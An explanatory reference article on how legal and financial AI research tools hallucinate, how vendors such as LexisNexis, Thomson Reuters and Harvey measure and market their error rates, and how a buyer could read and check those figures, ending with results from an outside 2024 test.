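# Hallucination in legal and financial AI reference tools: how vendors measure it and how a buyer could check

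## How these tools answer questions, and what counts as a hallucination

Legal and financial AI reference tools give written answers to questions asked in ordinary language, with links to sources. The sources are court decisions and statutes for lawyers, and company filings, earnings calls and market data for analysts. The tools write their answers with a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. The model sometimes hallucinates, meaning that it writes something false, or writes something true but links it to a source that does not support it. Published figures on how often this happens are hard to compare, mostly because people count different things.

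### The products

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. LexisNexis launched an assistant called Lexis+ AI in October 2023 and renamed it in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé*. The assistant's sources include case law, statutes, treatises, law reviews, the customer's own documents and the web, according to LexisNexis' *Legal AI for research and legal strategy*.

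Thomson Reuters released AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw in November 2023 and Ask Practical Law AI in January 2024. Ask Practical Law AI searches only the practice guides written by the company's own lawyers, a much smaller collection than Westlaw's. According to Thomson Reuters' *What is Deep Research?*, its newer product, Deep Research, makes a plan, picks search tools, searches repeatedly and writes a report with citations. The report comes with a log of the questions explored and the sources consulted, which the company's *What true deep research looks like* presents as an audit trail. Westlaw and LexisNexis each also have a citator, a service that flags cases that later courts have overruled or criticised. Westlaw's is KeyCite and LexisNexis's is Shepard's.

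On the financial side, AlphaSense sells Generative Search, which covers filings, call transcripts, brokers' research and interviews with experts. AlphaSense's *Get answers and insights using natural language with Generative Search* describes a lead agent (a program that plans and carries out steps by itself) that splits a question into tasks. One sub-agent might pull deal figures from a database while another looks for the press releases, and a last one combines the results. Bloomberg's equivalent is ASKB, a chat interface to the Bloomberg Terminal. Markets Media's *Bloomberg Introduces Agentic AI to the Terminal* (2026) reported in February, when the beta came out, that ASKB searches company documents, news, research and market data. Bloomberg's *De volgende evolutie van ASKB* (2026) accompanied the general release on 15 October.

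### From question to cited answer

All of these products use some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and a language model writes an answer from the results. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare this to an open-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of legal research tools. If a user asks what year *Brown v. Board of Education* was decided, a model working alone answers from what it retained in training, which is risky for an obscure case. A RAG system looks up the case and gives the model the record to use in its answer.

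That helps, but each step can still go wrong, and the three products in the test hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Magesh and colleagues ran the test in spring 2024 and the products have changed since, so their examples are still good evidence of where errors get in, but not of how common each error is now.

The system starts by turning the question into a search. One test question, taken from bar exam practice material, asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash. The legal issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI fetched material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, probably because it searched without first identifying the issue. A financial tool can also run the wrong search. Generative Search covers the past 12 months unless the user gives another period, so a search for a company's debt "since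 the merger" may not go back far enough to include the merger.

To search, many systems convert the question and the documents into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and fetch the nearest matches. These matches can be irrelevant. For a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining moral turpitude, a different concept. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a judge with a different name, probably because the plaintiff was called Luther and the short order used the word "judge" nine times.

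With financial data, the tool may also have to choose between databases. Generative Search takes standard measures such as revenue from one dataset and company-specific ones, such as sales by segment, from another. AlphaSense's *Generative Search integrates structured financial data directly into AI-generated responses* explains that the tool makes this choice automatically, under rules that stop it from mixing two providers' data for the same metric. Those rules remove one source of error, but the system can still match a question to the wrong metric or period.

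The system next selects passages to give to the model, since whole documents are often too long. In law, a passage can be on topic and still not apply, because it comes from the wrong state or a later court has overruled it. Lexis+ AI once gave the "undue burden" test as the standard for abortion restrictions, citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, although the Supreme Court had discarded that test in 2022. *Reynolds* was still good law and had a positive Shepard's symbol, but the passage described an older case that was no longer good law.

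The model can be given the right passage and still misread it. For example, Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. In the cited passage, the court was only describing what the defendant, the company behind the game, had announced.

Last, the system attaches citations. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool state rules from overruled cases with no citation. They suspected that the tool added citations in a second pass, after writing the text, and left out any case with a red KeyCite flag. If so, a filter meant to protect readers removed the citations from the statements they most needed to check.

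The mix of causes differed by product. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's tool. These shares overlap because an answer could have more than one cause. They are also partly guesswork, because the researchers could see which documents each system had retrieved but not which passages reached the model.

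Newer products try to fix the early steps. LexisNexis now has an agent that breaks a prompt into legal questions before it looks for authorities, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Unveils the Next Generation of Its Protégé General AI* (2025). The plane crash answer lacked roughly this step. But the breakdown can be wrong, and then every later search starts from the wrong question. A visible plan or log at least gives the user a chance to notice the error. Bloomberg goes a little further for data answers by supplying the query code, so a user who can read it can see which figures the system requested.

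### Correctness and groundedness

Magesh and colleagues grade each response separately on whether it is correct and whether its sources support it. They illustrate the grading with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The correct answer is yes, under *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015).

| Label | Response to the query | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and grounded | Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | No |
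| Correct but misgrounded | Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Yes |
| Correct but ungrounded | Yes, with no citation | No |
| Incorrect | No such right exists | Yes |
| Refusal | The tool cannot answer and suggests another query | No |

A response is correct if it is factually right and relevant to the query, even if it answers only part of the question. It is incorrect if it contains any factual error, such as one wrong date in a page of good analysis. It is a refusal if it gives no answer or an irrelevant one.

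Groundedness applies only to correct responses. A response is grounded if its key factual claims cite relevant legal documents that support them. It is misgrounded if it cites a source that does not apply or that it misinterprets, and ungrounded if its key claims have no citations. Magesh and colleagues class ungrounded answers with refusals as "incomplete", reasoning that an answer without sources leaves out something the lawyer needs but asserts nothing false.

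Computer scientists often use "grounded" more loosely, for text that is faithful to whatever documents the system retrieved. An answer that accurately summarises a case from the wrong state is grounded in this sense but misgrounded in the legal sense. The legal sense is more useful to a buyer, who pays for the search and the writing together.

Some vendors have used "hallucination" more narrowly. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to mean only invented cases, statutes or regulations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which is true, at best, in the sense that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet that standard.

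The same labels apply in finance. In this invented example, an analyst asks for a toolmaker's revenue for fiscal 2025. The tool gives $412 million and links to the income statement in the company's 2025 annual report. That statement lists revenue, in millions, of 447 for 2025, 412 for 2024 and 398 for 2023, so the tool has given the 2024 figure. The answer is incorrect, but anyone who checks it by searching the page for "412" will find the number and miss the error. Revenue growth calculated from the wrong years would also be wrong, at 3.5% (412 against 398) instead of 8.5% (447 against 412). If the tool instead gave the right $447 million but linked to the 2024 report, which came out before the 2025 results existed, the answer would be correct but misgrounded.

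### Five ways a citation can be wrong

"Misgrounded" covers a lot of different mistakes. A finer list comes from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, who worked from faulty citations in real American court filings:

- A non-existent citation points to no real case. One litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", and there is no such decision.
- A mismatched case name joins the name of one case to the reference of another. A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.
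- A wrong pincite gives the right case but the wrong page, say 511 when the supporting text is on 514.
- A misquotation puts words in quotation marks that the source does not contain. It can be as small as "resides within" for "falls within".
- Misrepresented content is a real case cited for something it does not support. One brief used *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a point about identifying the exact defamatory words, and the opinion has nothing on the subject.

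One citation can have several of these faults at once.

A buyer can catch non-existent citations and mismatched names by looking up each reference in a database and comparing the case name. This check is reliable only if the database is complete. In the test set that Liu and colleagues built, 132 sound citations returned nothing from CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. Anyone who has the full text can also catch misquotations by using a program to search for the exact words.

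Pincites are harder to check because the official page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and Lexis. A checker without a subscription may not be able to find page 514. Someone who finds the page still has to decide whether it supports the point. Checking for misrepresented content always requires reading the source, and sometimes other material too. Magesh and colleagues found that the reason for an error often lay outside the cited document, because a later case had superseded it or the law had changed. A citator helps with such errors, but it would not have caught the *Reynolds* answer, where the flag on the cited case was fine.

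The same distinction applies to filings. Checking whether a company filed an annual report for 2025 takes a lookup, but checking whether a figure in the report, such as 412, is for 2025 requires reading the column heading.

### What a rate counts

Whoever measures a hallucination rate chooses which errors count in the numerator and whether the denominator is answers, sentences, claims or citations, with or without refusals. Magesh and colleagues count responses. Liu and colleagues, in an experiment with ChatGPT models, count citations and include only non-existent citations and mismatched names in the numerator, so they call their result a lower bound.

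Here is an invented set of responses to ten questions. A claim counts as wrong if it is false or has a citation that does not support it.

| Type of response | Responses | Claims | Wrong claims | Citations | Bad citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and grounded | 5 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Contains one false statement, uncited | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Long, with three claims their citations do not support | 1 | 12 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
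| Correct but ungrounded | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 4 | 28 | 3 |

Two of the ten responses contain a hallucination, so the answer-level rate is 20%, or 25% if the two refusals are excluded. Four of the 40 claims are wrong, so the claim-level rate is 10%. If the eight answers contain 25 sentences and two of the wrong claims share a sentence, the sentence-level rate is 3 in 25, or 12%. The citation-level rate is 3 in 28, or about 11%, which excludes the false statement that has no citation. If only one of the three bad citations points to a case that does not exist, a vendor who counts only invented cases can report 1 in 28, or under 4%. From the same ten responses, a critic can correctly calculate a rate of 25%, and the vendor's figure is also arithmetically correct.

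Refusals can lower a tool's hallucination rate over all questions, which equals its rate over answered questions multiplied by the share of questions it answers. A tool that refuses 60% of questions and hallucinates in half of its answers scores 20% over all questions, the same as a tool that answers everything and hallucinates in one answer out of five. Most buyers would not consider these tools equally good. Magesh and colleagues sensibly report both rates.

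Refusals can also be hard to classify. AlphaSense tells users that Generative Search will report finding no relevant content instead of making something up, which is the right response if the collection has nothing on the point. Similarly, Magesh and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned finding no pertinent sources, but only for questions built on a false premise.

A longer answer also has more claims that could be wrong. Answers from Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 10% for five claims and 33% for twenty. Real errors are not independent, since one bad case at the search stage can make several claims in the same answer wrong. When errors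 cluster in this way, fewer answers contain an error than the formula gives for the same claim-level rate.

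## What legal and financial vendors publish about their own error rates

For the first year or so, legal vendors mostly published promises instead of error rates. They published figures later, but each vendor chose its own unit and test questions, so a buyer cannot compare the figures directly.

### From "hallucination-free" to "trust but verify"

LexisNexis opened Lexis+ AI to all its American customers on 25 October 2023. Before then, only a preview group that began with some of the largest American law firms had used it, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023). Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis announces the general availability of Lexis+ AI for US customers* reported that the tool would provide hallucination-free, linked citations and check all of them against Shepard's.

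The next spring, Wellen, the company's vice president of product management, explained the promise in a blog post, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*. Wellen wrote that no generative AI tool could be 100% accurate, but that the linked citations in Lexis+ AI were "100% hallucination-free". The promise did not cover citations without a link, which Wellen called rare and told users to check.

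LexisNexis later reworded the post. In the new version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen (2024) promises "verified and reliable" citations and omits the opening paragraph about the hallucination-free launch. The British version, Wellen's *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, keeps that paragraph, in which the company says its launch slogan raised eyebrows, but leaves out the word "hallucination-free".

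The reworded post lists five checks that the system runs on each prompt. Four concern search and ranking, such as preferring recent results and cases with good Shepard's signals. The fifth confirms that the cited cases are real. This check covers non-existent cases and perhaps mismatched names, but not wrong pincites, misquotations or misrepresented content.

The new wording is safer for LexisNexis but less useful to a buyer. One linked citation to an invented case would have disproved the old promise, but it is hard to say what would disprove "reliable". Neither version includes an error rate. The numbers in them are about speed: answers twice as fast as Westlaw's, and up to 11 hours saved a week, according to users in a preview survey.

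By 2025 the company's advice had become more cautious. In May, LexisNexis (2025) listed ways in which Lexis+ AI "reduces" the risk of hallucination, including links to primary sources and the use of case law that Shepard's editors have reviewed. In August, LexisNexis (2025) told users to trust only linked citations and to vet each one before using it. But a copy of a LexisNexis sign-on page stored in February 2026 still carried the old slogan, "linked hallucination-free legal citations".

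Other vendors also softened their claims. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, compared old and new copies of vendors' websites for a 2026 LLRX review, *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. Casetext, the start-up that built the legal assistant CoCounsel, had written that it "does not make up facts", because it either answered from known sources or did not answer. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext in August 2023. When Thomson Reuters introduced its own AI research tool on Westlaw, it wrote that the tool avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content, but in the same article it told lawyers to check the sources and treat the answer as a starting point. It later marketed CoCounsel as reducing hallucinations.

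Until mid-2024, vLex's page for its assistant Vincent promised that the tool would refer only to real cases and materials. The company then replaced that promise with "trust but verify", but in February 2025 it still contrasted Vincent with general-purpose tools "prone to hallucination". CourtAid, a small vendor, claimed in December 2023 to eliminate the potential for hallucination. An Australian lawyer who used CourtAid together with ChatGPT is now listed in Charlotin's database.

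Charlotin expected to find that vendors had generally overclaimed and then backed down, but he reports that he was partly wrong. He found little sign that Harvey, which sells an AI assistant to law firms, had ever promised answers free of hallucinations. He found no evidence against Legora, a competitor, either, but this is weak evidence because few old copies of its site survive. His review covers only written marketing. He suspects that sales and training staff were more optimistic, and quotes a lawyer who said that presenters from the vendor Eve had assured his firm of safeguards. Eve's website uses the "trust but verify" slogan.

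Some customers relied on the early claims. In one American case, according to LLRX, a lawyer defended faulty citations by quoting to the court a paragraph in which LexisNexis made its hallucination-free claim. The court fined the lawyer $3,500.

"Trust but verify" is better advice than "hallucination-free", but a buyer can't tell from it how much verifying a tool will require. If 10% of a tool's citations are bad, a lawyer checking memos with 30 citations each will find about three in every memo. If 0.1% are bad, there will be one in about 33 memos, and the lawyer may well stop checking before reaching it.

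An accuracy percentage is of little use to a buyer unless the vendor defines it. Thomson Reuters' marketing page *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom* contrasts "95%+ accuracy rates" for AI built on curated legal databases with 60–70% for public AI tools. It names no test, questions or source for either number. In 2024 the company gave a figure of about 90% for its own research tool. If 95% is the share of answers with no error, a lawyer who asks four questions a day will get a wrong answer about once a week. If it is the share of correct statements, wrong answers could be much more common.

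### Harvey's 0.2%

Harvey published a hallucination rate, with a method, on 7 October 2024. *BigLaw Bench* (2024), a post named after the company's own collection of legal tasks, reported that Harvey's Assistant hallucinated in about 1 of 500 claims, or 0.2%, on those tasks. General-purpose models did worse on the same tasks, from 0.7% for Claude to 1.3% for Gemini. All of these systems are long out of date, so the figure is useful mainly as an example of how to read a vendor's published error rate.

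Harvey defined a hallucination as a factual claim that a source of truth can disprove. It measured errors of understanding and reasoning separately. For the test, it picked tasks that required reasoning over several long documents, because it had found models most prone to hallucinate on such tasks. A system of models split each answer into factual claims and judged each claim against the documents. People then reviewed all the judgments.

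In the last step, Harvey divided the number of sentences containing a hallucinated claim by the total number of sentences. The 0.2% is therefore a share of sentences, although Harvey described it as a share of claims. This mistake probably makes Harvey's error rate look higher than it was. If every sentence contains two claims and a sentence with an error usually has only one false claim, 1 in 500 sentences is about 1 in 1,000 claims.

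A lawyer reads whole answers, though. If each sentence has a 0.2% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, an answer of 40 sentences contains at least one with probability

1 − 0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 7.7%,

or about one answer in 13. At the same length, the 0.7% and 1.3% for the general models become about 25% and 41%. Errors in real answers tend to cluster, which lowers these numbers. Forty sentences at 0.2% contain 0.08 bad sentences on average, and if bad sentences always came four to an answer, only 2% of answers would have any. Harvey's sentence-level rate is compatible with either figure, and a buyer would need the counts for each answer to tell which is closer.

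The 7.7% and 0.2% figures aren't comparable to the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found for legal research tools. Harvey's system already had the right documents, while the research tools had to find theirs in a huge collection. Magesh and colleagues also counted reasoning errors and true claims with a wrong citation, which Harvey left out.

The line between a false claim and a reasoning error is not sharp either. Harvey has since described a task on American evidence law in which a model must separate statements that are not hearsay from statements that are hearsay but still admissible. Early models sometimes swapped the two groups. A grader could treat the swap as false statements about the law or as a failure to understand the distinction, and only the first would count towards the hallucination rate.

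That example comes from Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (February 2026). Harvey wrote that it still measures hallucination rates, but it gave no new figure. It now prefers to use expert-written criteria to score how well a model completes a task, and it reported that general models' scores had risen from about 60% to 90% since 2024. It has also released a separate benchmark for legal agents.

In March it added research problems in American case law, chosen because leading models could not solve them even with web search. Toulme (2026) explains in *Introducing BigLaw Bench* that an answer generally stops being helpful when it meets fewer than 60% of the required criteria. By that standard, an answer with good citations but slightly wrong analysis is still useful because it gives the lawyer a head start. That seems right as a view of usefulness, but Magesh and colleagues would mark the same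 answer incorrect and count it as a hallucination.

An answer loses points for leaving things out, and an extra false statement may not lower its score if no criterion covers the subject. A 90% task score therefore does not mean that 10% of the content is false.

Legora's benchmark also shows which models did better inside its product, but not how often any of them was wrong. Legora (2026) published the results in July as multiples of the average across models, and reported that improvements to its own software had raised quality by about 5% in two months. The benchmark is a subset of 5,161 cases. For each case, lawyers write a checklist covering the facts, analysis, citations and recommendations, with more weight on the important items. The cases come from real clients, so Legora keeps all but one private, which prevents AI developers from training on the questions but also prevents outsiders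 from checking the scores. GC AI, which sells an assistant to companies' legal departments, also reports a comparative result. On its *In-House Legal Bench*, which uses answer keys written by lawyers, its tool beat ChatGPT, the closest competitor, by 7 percentage points.

### Thomson Reuters' pass rates

Sixteen days after Harvey's post, Thomson Reuters published its first performance figures for CoCounsel. *Legal AI Benchmarking* (2024), by Jake Heller, the head of CoCounsel, explains how the company produced them. A lawyer on its Trust Team writes a test and does the task by hand to produce an "ideal response", which colleagues review. CoCounsel then does the same task, and a lawyer compares the two responses point by point. The output fails if it contains a hallucination or a factual error, or if it omits any detail the lawyer considers critical. The team turns these comparisons into instructions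 for a model that can grade more than 1,500 tests a night. Lawyers review the failures and spot-check the passes.

In one test Heller describes, CoCounsel had to say whether a customer's contract can pass, without the provider's consent, to a company that acquires the customer. The ideal short answer was "Yes, with 30 days' prior written notice", and CoCounsel's was "Yes, with notice". The grading model passed it because CoCounsel's longer answer included the 30 days. Most lawyers would probably agree, but a stricter grader could judge the short answer alone and fail it, and choices like this affect the pass rate.

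In an addendum to the post, Thomson Reuters gave the results for four skills, with 89 to 98 tests each. CoCounsel passed 98.8% of the tests on extracting contract data, 96.6% on reviewing documents, 95.6% on searching a database and 90.6% on summarising. The company found no hallucinations among the failures. It explained that summaries often failed because they lacked a detail the tester thought important.

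These percentages imply about 17 failures in some 370 tests. Zero hallucinations is a good result, but the tests were too few to show that the rate is near zero. A skill that hallucinated in 3.3% of tasks would still complete 90 tests without a hallucination about 5% of the time. If all four skills have the same rate, the equivalent figure for the pooled tests is about 0.8%. Both calculations assume that the tests resemble what customers ask and that the graders missed nothing. Heller says the team may drop a test if its lawyers cannot agree on the answer, so some of the more contestable questions may be missing.

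The tests also provide little evidence about legal research. In the published samples, CoCounsel already has the documents and must find something in them, such as the date an office received a USB stick. "Search a Database" here means searching litigation records. None of the four samples requires the tool to find and cite case law, the task that produced the errors in the previous section.

A further difficulty is that vendors use their tests to improve their products. *From Testcase to Trust* (Alexander and Nodler, 2025) gives an example from Thomson Reuters' move of CoCounsel's document review skill to a new model. Asked which medications a patient was taking, the new model listed drugs that the patient had stopped taking and missed the two current ones, both aspirin. Engineers kept rewriting the skill's instructions and retesting until the case passed 99% to 100% of the time. Other tests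 that had shown the same fault also began to pass.

Tuning a product against a set of tests is good engineering and benefits customers, but afterward the pass rate on those tests no longer estimates how the tool will do on new questions. To estimate that, the company would need held-out questions, which the people tuning the product have never seen. Alexander and Nodler mention that Thomson Reuters rotates its datasets, which helps, but they don't report a score on new questions.

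### CoCoBench

Thomson Reuters introduced a larger test, CoCoBench, on 4 May 2026 in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026). Practising lawyers write the tasks, supply realistic documents and draft the reference answers. More than 100 legal experts had contributed, and lawyers and engineers had spent over 15,000 hours on the work. *The Next Phase of Professional AI Is Here* (Hron, 2026) reports that there were more than 1,000 tasks by 22 June.

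The tasks are much bigger than the 2024 ones. In one, a client has just received an antitrust complaint and wants to know how strong the claims are and what defences it has. The tool gets only the complaint and has to pick out the facts, research the law on each claim and defence, and write a memo to the client. A former antitrust partner at a large law firm wrote the task from his own experience.

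CoCoBench also separates properly supported claims from those that have no citation, rest on bad reasoning, cite a fabricated authority or are attributed to the wrong source. Among misattributed claims, it distinguishes those whose cited passage partly supports a reasonable inference from those whose real support is in a different authority. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, argues that misattribution can be more dangerous than fabrication, because the case exists, the statement sounds right and the citation is in the proper format. Dan Ivtsan, who runs AI products at the legal technology company Steno, makes the same point in Steno's *Dan Ivtsan in Legal Reader*.

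These classes map closely onto ungrounded claims, fabricated sources and misgrounded claims. Thomson Reuters' test is therefore designed to produce the numbers a buyer would want, such as the share of claims in CoCounsel's memos that have the wrong source attached. But the August post gives no rate for any class, and refers readers to a longer technical article for the method.

The vendor of CoCounsel Legal reports a review of the tool's work on 50 complex tasks. Each task would have taken a lawyer an estimated six hours on average, and the tool took less than eight minutes. Experienced attorneys judged the tool's response stronger than the lawyer-written reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

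That is impressive, and an average speedup of at least 45 times would alone matter to any law firm. But on about 60% of the tasks, the attorneys found the tool's work equal to the reference or weaker. Alexander doesn't say how many were equal and how many weaker, or whether the reviewers knew which answer came from the tool. The sample is also small. If the count was 19 of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 52%.

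A reviewer can prefer an answer that contains a false citation if it is otherwise fuller and better organised. Another Thomson Reuters study, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence of what lawyers respond to. Experts compared answers from a system built on the company's own language model, also called Thomson, with answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, without knowing which was which. On legal questions, they rated Thomson's answers 5 to 10 points higher out of 100 for completeness, but between 1.2 points lower and 2.4 points higher for legal soundness. So experts can clearly prefer one system's answers when the two systems differ little in correctness.

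Thomson Reuters also describes safeguards in the newer CoCounsel. Artificial Lawyer's *Next Gen CoCounsel To Offer ‘Fiduciary-Grade’ Legal AI* reports that one of them, a record called a citation ledger, prevents the agent from citing anything it did not retrieve. If the ledger works as described, it should stop nearly all fabricated sources, but the tool could still retrieve a real case and misread it.

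### A published score for citation support

The most detailed figure from any of these vendors is in the same August 2026 paper on the Thomson model. Chen and colleagues tested their model and several others in the same research system, which plans a search, sends out workers to collect evidence and writes a report with citations. They used 53 legal questions, written by specialists who mostly had more than ten years of experience, and 48 tax questions.

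The paper uses "factuality" to mean whether citations support claims. Language models break the report into small, checkable claims. A grading model, GPT-4.1 unless the paper notes otherwise, gives each claim 1 point if the sources cited in the same paragraph fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. If a claim has no support in its own paragraph, the grader checks whether it follows from another claim that has already passed, so that a report need not repeat the same citation. The score is the average over all claims.

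On the legal questions, Thomson's larger version scored 0.83, compared with 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.82 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5.4. Thomson's smaller version scored 0.87, and Qwen3.5, the open model from which Thomson Reuters built Thomson, scored 0.85. On tax questions, the larger version scored 0.80, behind several rivals at 0.88. Thomson Reuters published these scores even though they show its larger model behind some rivals, which makes them more credible.

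It would be wrong to read 0.83 as a 17% hallucination rate. Because partial support earns half a point, quite different mixtures give the same score:

| | Fully supported | Partly supported | Unsupported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No partial support | 83% | 0% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Some of each | 75% | 16% | 9% | 0.83 |
| No unsupported claims | 66% | 34% | 0% | 0.83 |

Between 0% and 17% of the claims could be unsupported, and between 17% and 34% lacked full support. "Unsupported" includes true claims that have no citation, which this reference does not count as hallucinations. The grader leaves out any cited source it cannot retrieve, so an invented case has the same effect on the score as a website that blocks automated access. Chen and colleagues note that failed retrieval was very rare with their internal tools.

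The score misses other errors. A claim that accurately reports an overruled case gets full marks if it cites that case, so the "undue burden" answer from the previous section could have passed. Completeness is scored separately, using a checklist for each question. In one example from the paper, about a former employee suing over a bad reference, the grader checks whether the report says that New York law does not treat pure opinion as defamation and, as a separate item, whether it mentions the exception for opinions that imply undisclosed facts.

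The research system is not a product, as Chen and colleagues point out, so 0.83 is not CoCounsel's rate either. Hron wrote in June that Thomson would first appear in a CoCounsel feature that extracts answers from large sets of documents, which is a different task from writing a cited research report.

A reader could mistake another figure in the paper for a hallucination rate. In a safety test, Thomson's larger version passed about 90% of 2,700 prompts on the reliability of information when allowed to reason first. A third of those prompts were labelled "hallucination", and the rest tested for unverifiable claims and for relying too readily on what the user said. Another language model generated most of the prompts for the whole safety test and graded the answers, and nobody compared its grades with human judgments. The results may help compare models, but they don't estimate errors in legal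 work.

### Figures for finance

The same paper includes a result from Vals AI, an outside evaluator, which ran Thomson's larger version on a finance benchmark called FAB v2. The system scored 38.96%, or 42.08% when it wrote three candidate answers and combined them into a final one. Subtracting these scores from 100 does not give a hallucination rate, for the same reason as with Harvey's task scores.

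The AlphaSense and Bloomberg features described earlier are safeguards and don't measure error rates, but a buyer could use them to decide which rates to ask for. One is how often the tool returns the right metric for the right period. Another is how often it reports that it found nothing when the collection does contain the answer.

If a financial vendor does offer a hallucination rate, its treatment of reasoning errors matters even more than in law, because analysts so often ask for calculated figures. The invented toolmaker's revenue rose from $412 million in 2024 to $447 million in 2025, an increase of 8.5%. Suppose a tool copies both figures correctly from the filing but divides the increase by the 2025 figure and reports 7.8%. Under a rule like Harvey's, a grader could class the mistake as faulty reasoning and leave it out of the hallucination rate, even though an analyst might use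 the wrong growth rate in a valuation model.

### The claims compared

| Claim | What it counts | Questions | Grader | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellen, for LexisNexis: linked citations "100% hallucination-free" | Apparently, whether linked cases are real | None given | None given | A subscriber can look up linked cases, but there is no test to repeat |
| Thomson Reuters: "95%+ accuracy" | Not defined | None given | None given | No |
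| Harvey, 2024: 0.2% | Sentences with a claim the documents disprove, without reasoning errors | BigLaw Bench tasks with several long documents | Models, then human review | Only roughly: Harvey gives the formula but not the grading instructions |
| Thomson Reuters, 2024: 90.6% to 98.8% | Tasks with no critical omission, factual error or hallucination | 89 to 98 for each of four skills | Its own lawyers and a model | No, though four sample tests are public |
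| Alexander, for Thomson Reuters, 2026: nearly 40% | Tasks where the tool's answer was stronger than the reference answer | 50 long CoCoBench tasks | Experienced attorneys | Not from the post, which describes only one task |
| Legora, 2026: multiples of an average | Weighted share of checklist items met | Private cases from law firms and Legora's own lawyers | Legora, with lawyers' checklists | Only for the one released case |
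| Chen and colleagues, 2026: 0.83 | Claims their citations support, with half credit for partial support | 53 legal research questions | A language model | The scoring, largely; the searches need licensed databases |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026: 38.96% in finance | Score on finance tasks | FAB v2 | Vals AI | An outsider already ran it, but it is not a hallucination rate |

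## An outside test of Lexis and Westlaw products

The best-known figures from outside the companies come from a spring 2024 test by Magesh and colleagues, who put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI. All three legal products hallucinated. Both companies replied that their own testing showed far fewer errors. The published counts are detailed enough to test some possible reasons for the disagreement.

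### The questions and the procedure

The largest group, 80 questions, covered general legal research. It included 20 bar exam practice questions, 20 requests to state a well-known rule ("What are the four fair use factors?") and 20 questions on how one Supreme Court case had treated another. The other 20 asked for definitions of legal doctrines, and half of those began with an irrelevant paragraph.

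The answers to another 70 questions depended on place or time. Most federal appeals courts in the United States cover a region called a circuit, and they sometimes disagree. One question asked whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Others concerned local court rules, recent changes in the law and issues that the Supreme Court had decided since 2000.

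Twenty-two questions rested on a false premise. One asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels. The last 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion or when a court decided a case.

The researchers preregistered the questions on 22 March 2024, which means they deposited the list before running the test, so they could not keep only the questions that the tools got wrong. They reworded a few later, but leaving those out lowers the hallucination rate only from 33% to 31% for Westlaw and from 17% to 16% for Lexis+ AI.

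The researchers pasted each question by hand into a new conversation. They tested Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between 22 March and 22 April, and Westlaw's tool between 23 and 27 May. They ran GPT-4 without search and instructed it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. That instruction probably raised its error rate. A lawyer therefore can't learn much from the comparison about how a legal product would do against a current chatbot that can search the web.

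The researchers also graded by hand, using the labels described in the first section, and a second grader agreed with the original label on 85% of a sample. The grading was lenient about omissions and strict about mistakes, even ones irrelevant to the question. When a question asked for a citation, leaving out the court or getting the year wrong by one also counted as a hallucination. This rule hardly affects the totals. Without the ten citation questions, Westlaw's hallucination rate would be 32%.

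### Results

Magesh and colleagues show their 95% confidence intervals as bars on a chart, without numbers. The ranges in brackets below come from applying Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, to their counts.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% (58–71%) | 18% (14–24%) | 17% (12–23%) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% (35–49%) | 25% (20–32%) | 33% (27–39%) |
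| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% (15–26%) | 63% (57–70%) | 17% (12–23%) |
| GPT-4 | 49% (42–55%) | 8% (5–13%) | 43% (36–50%) |

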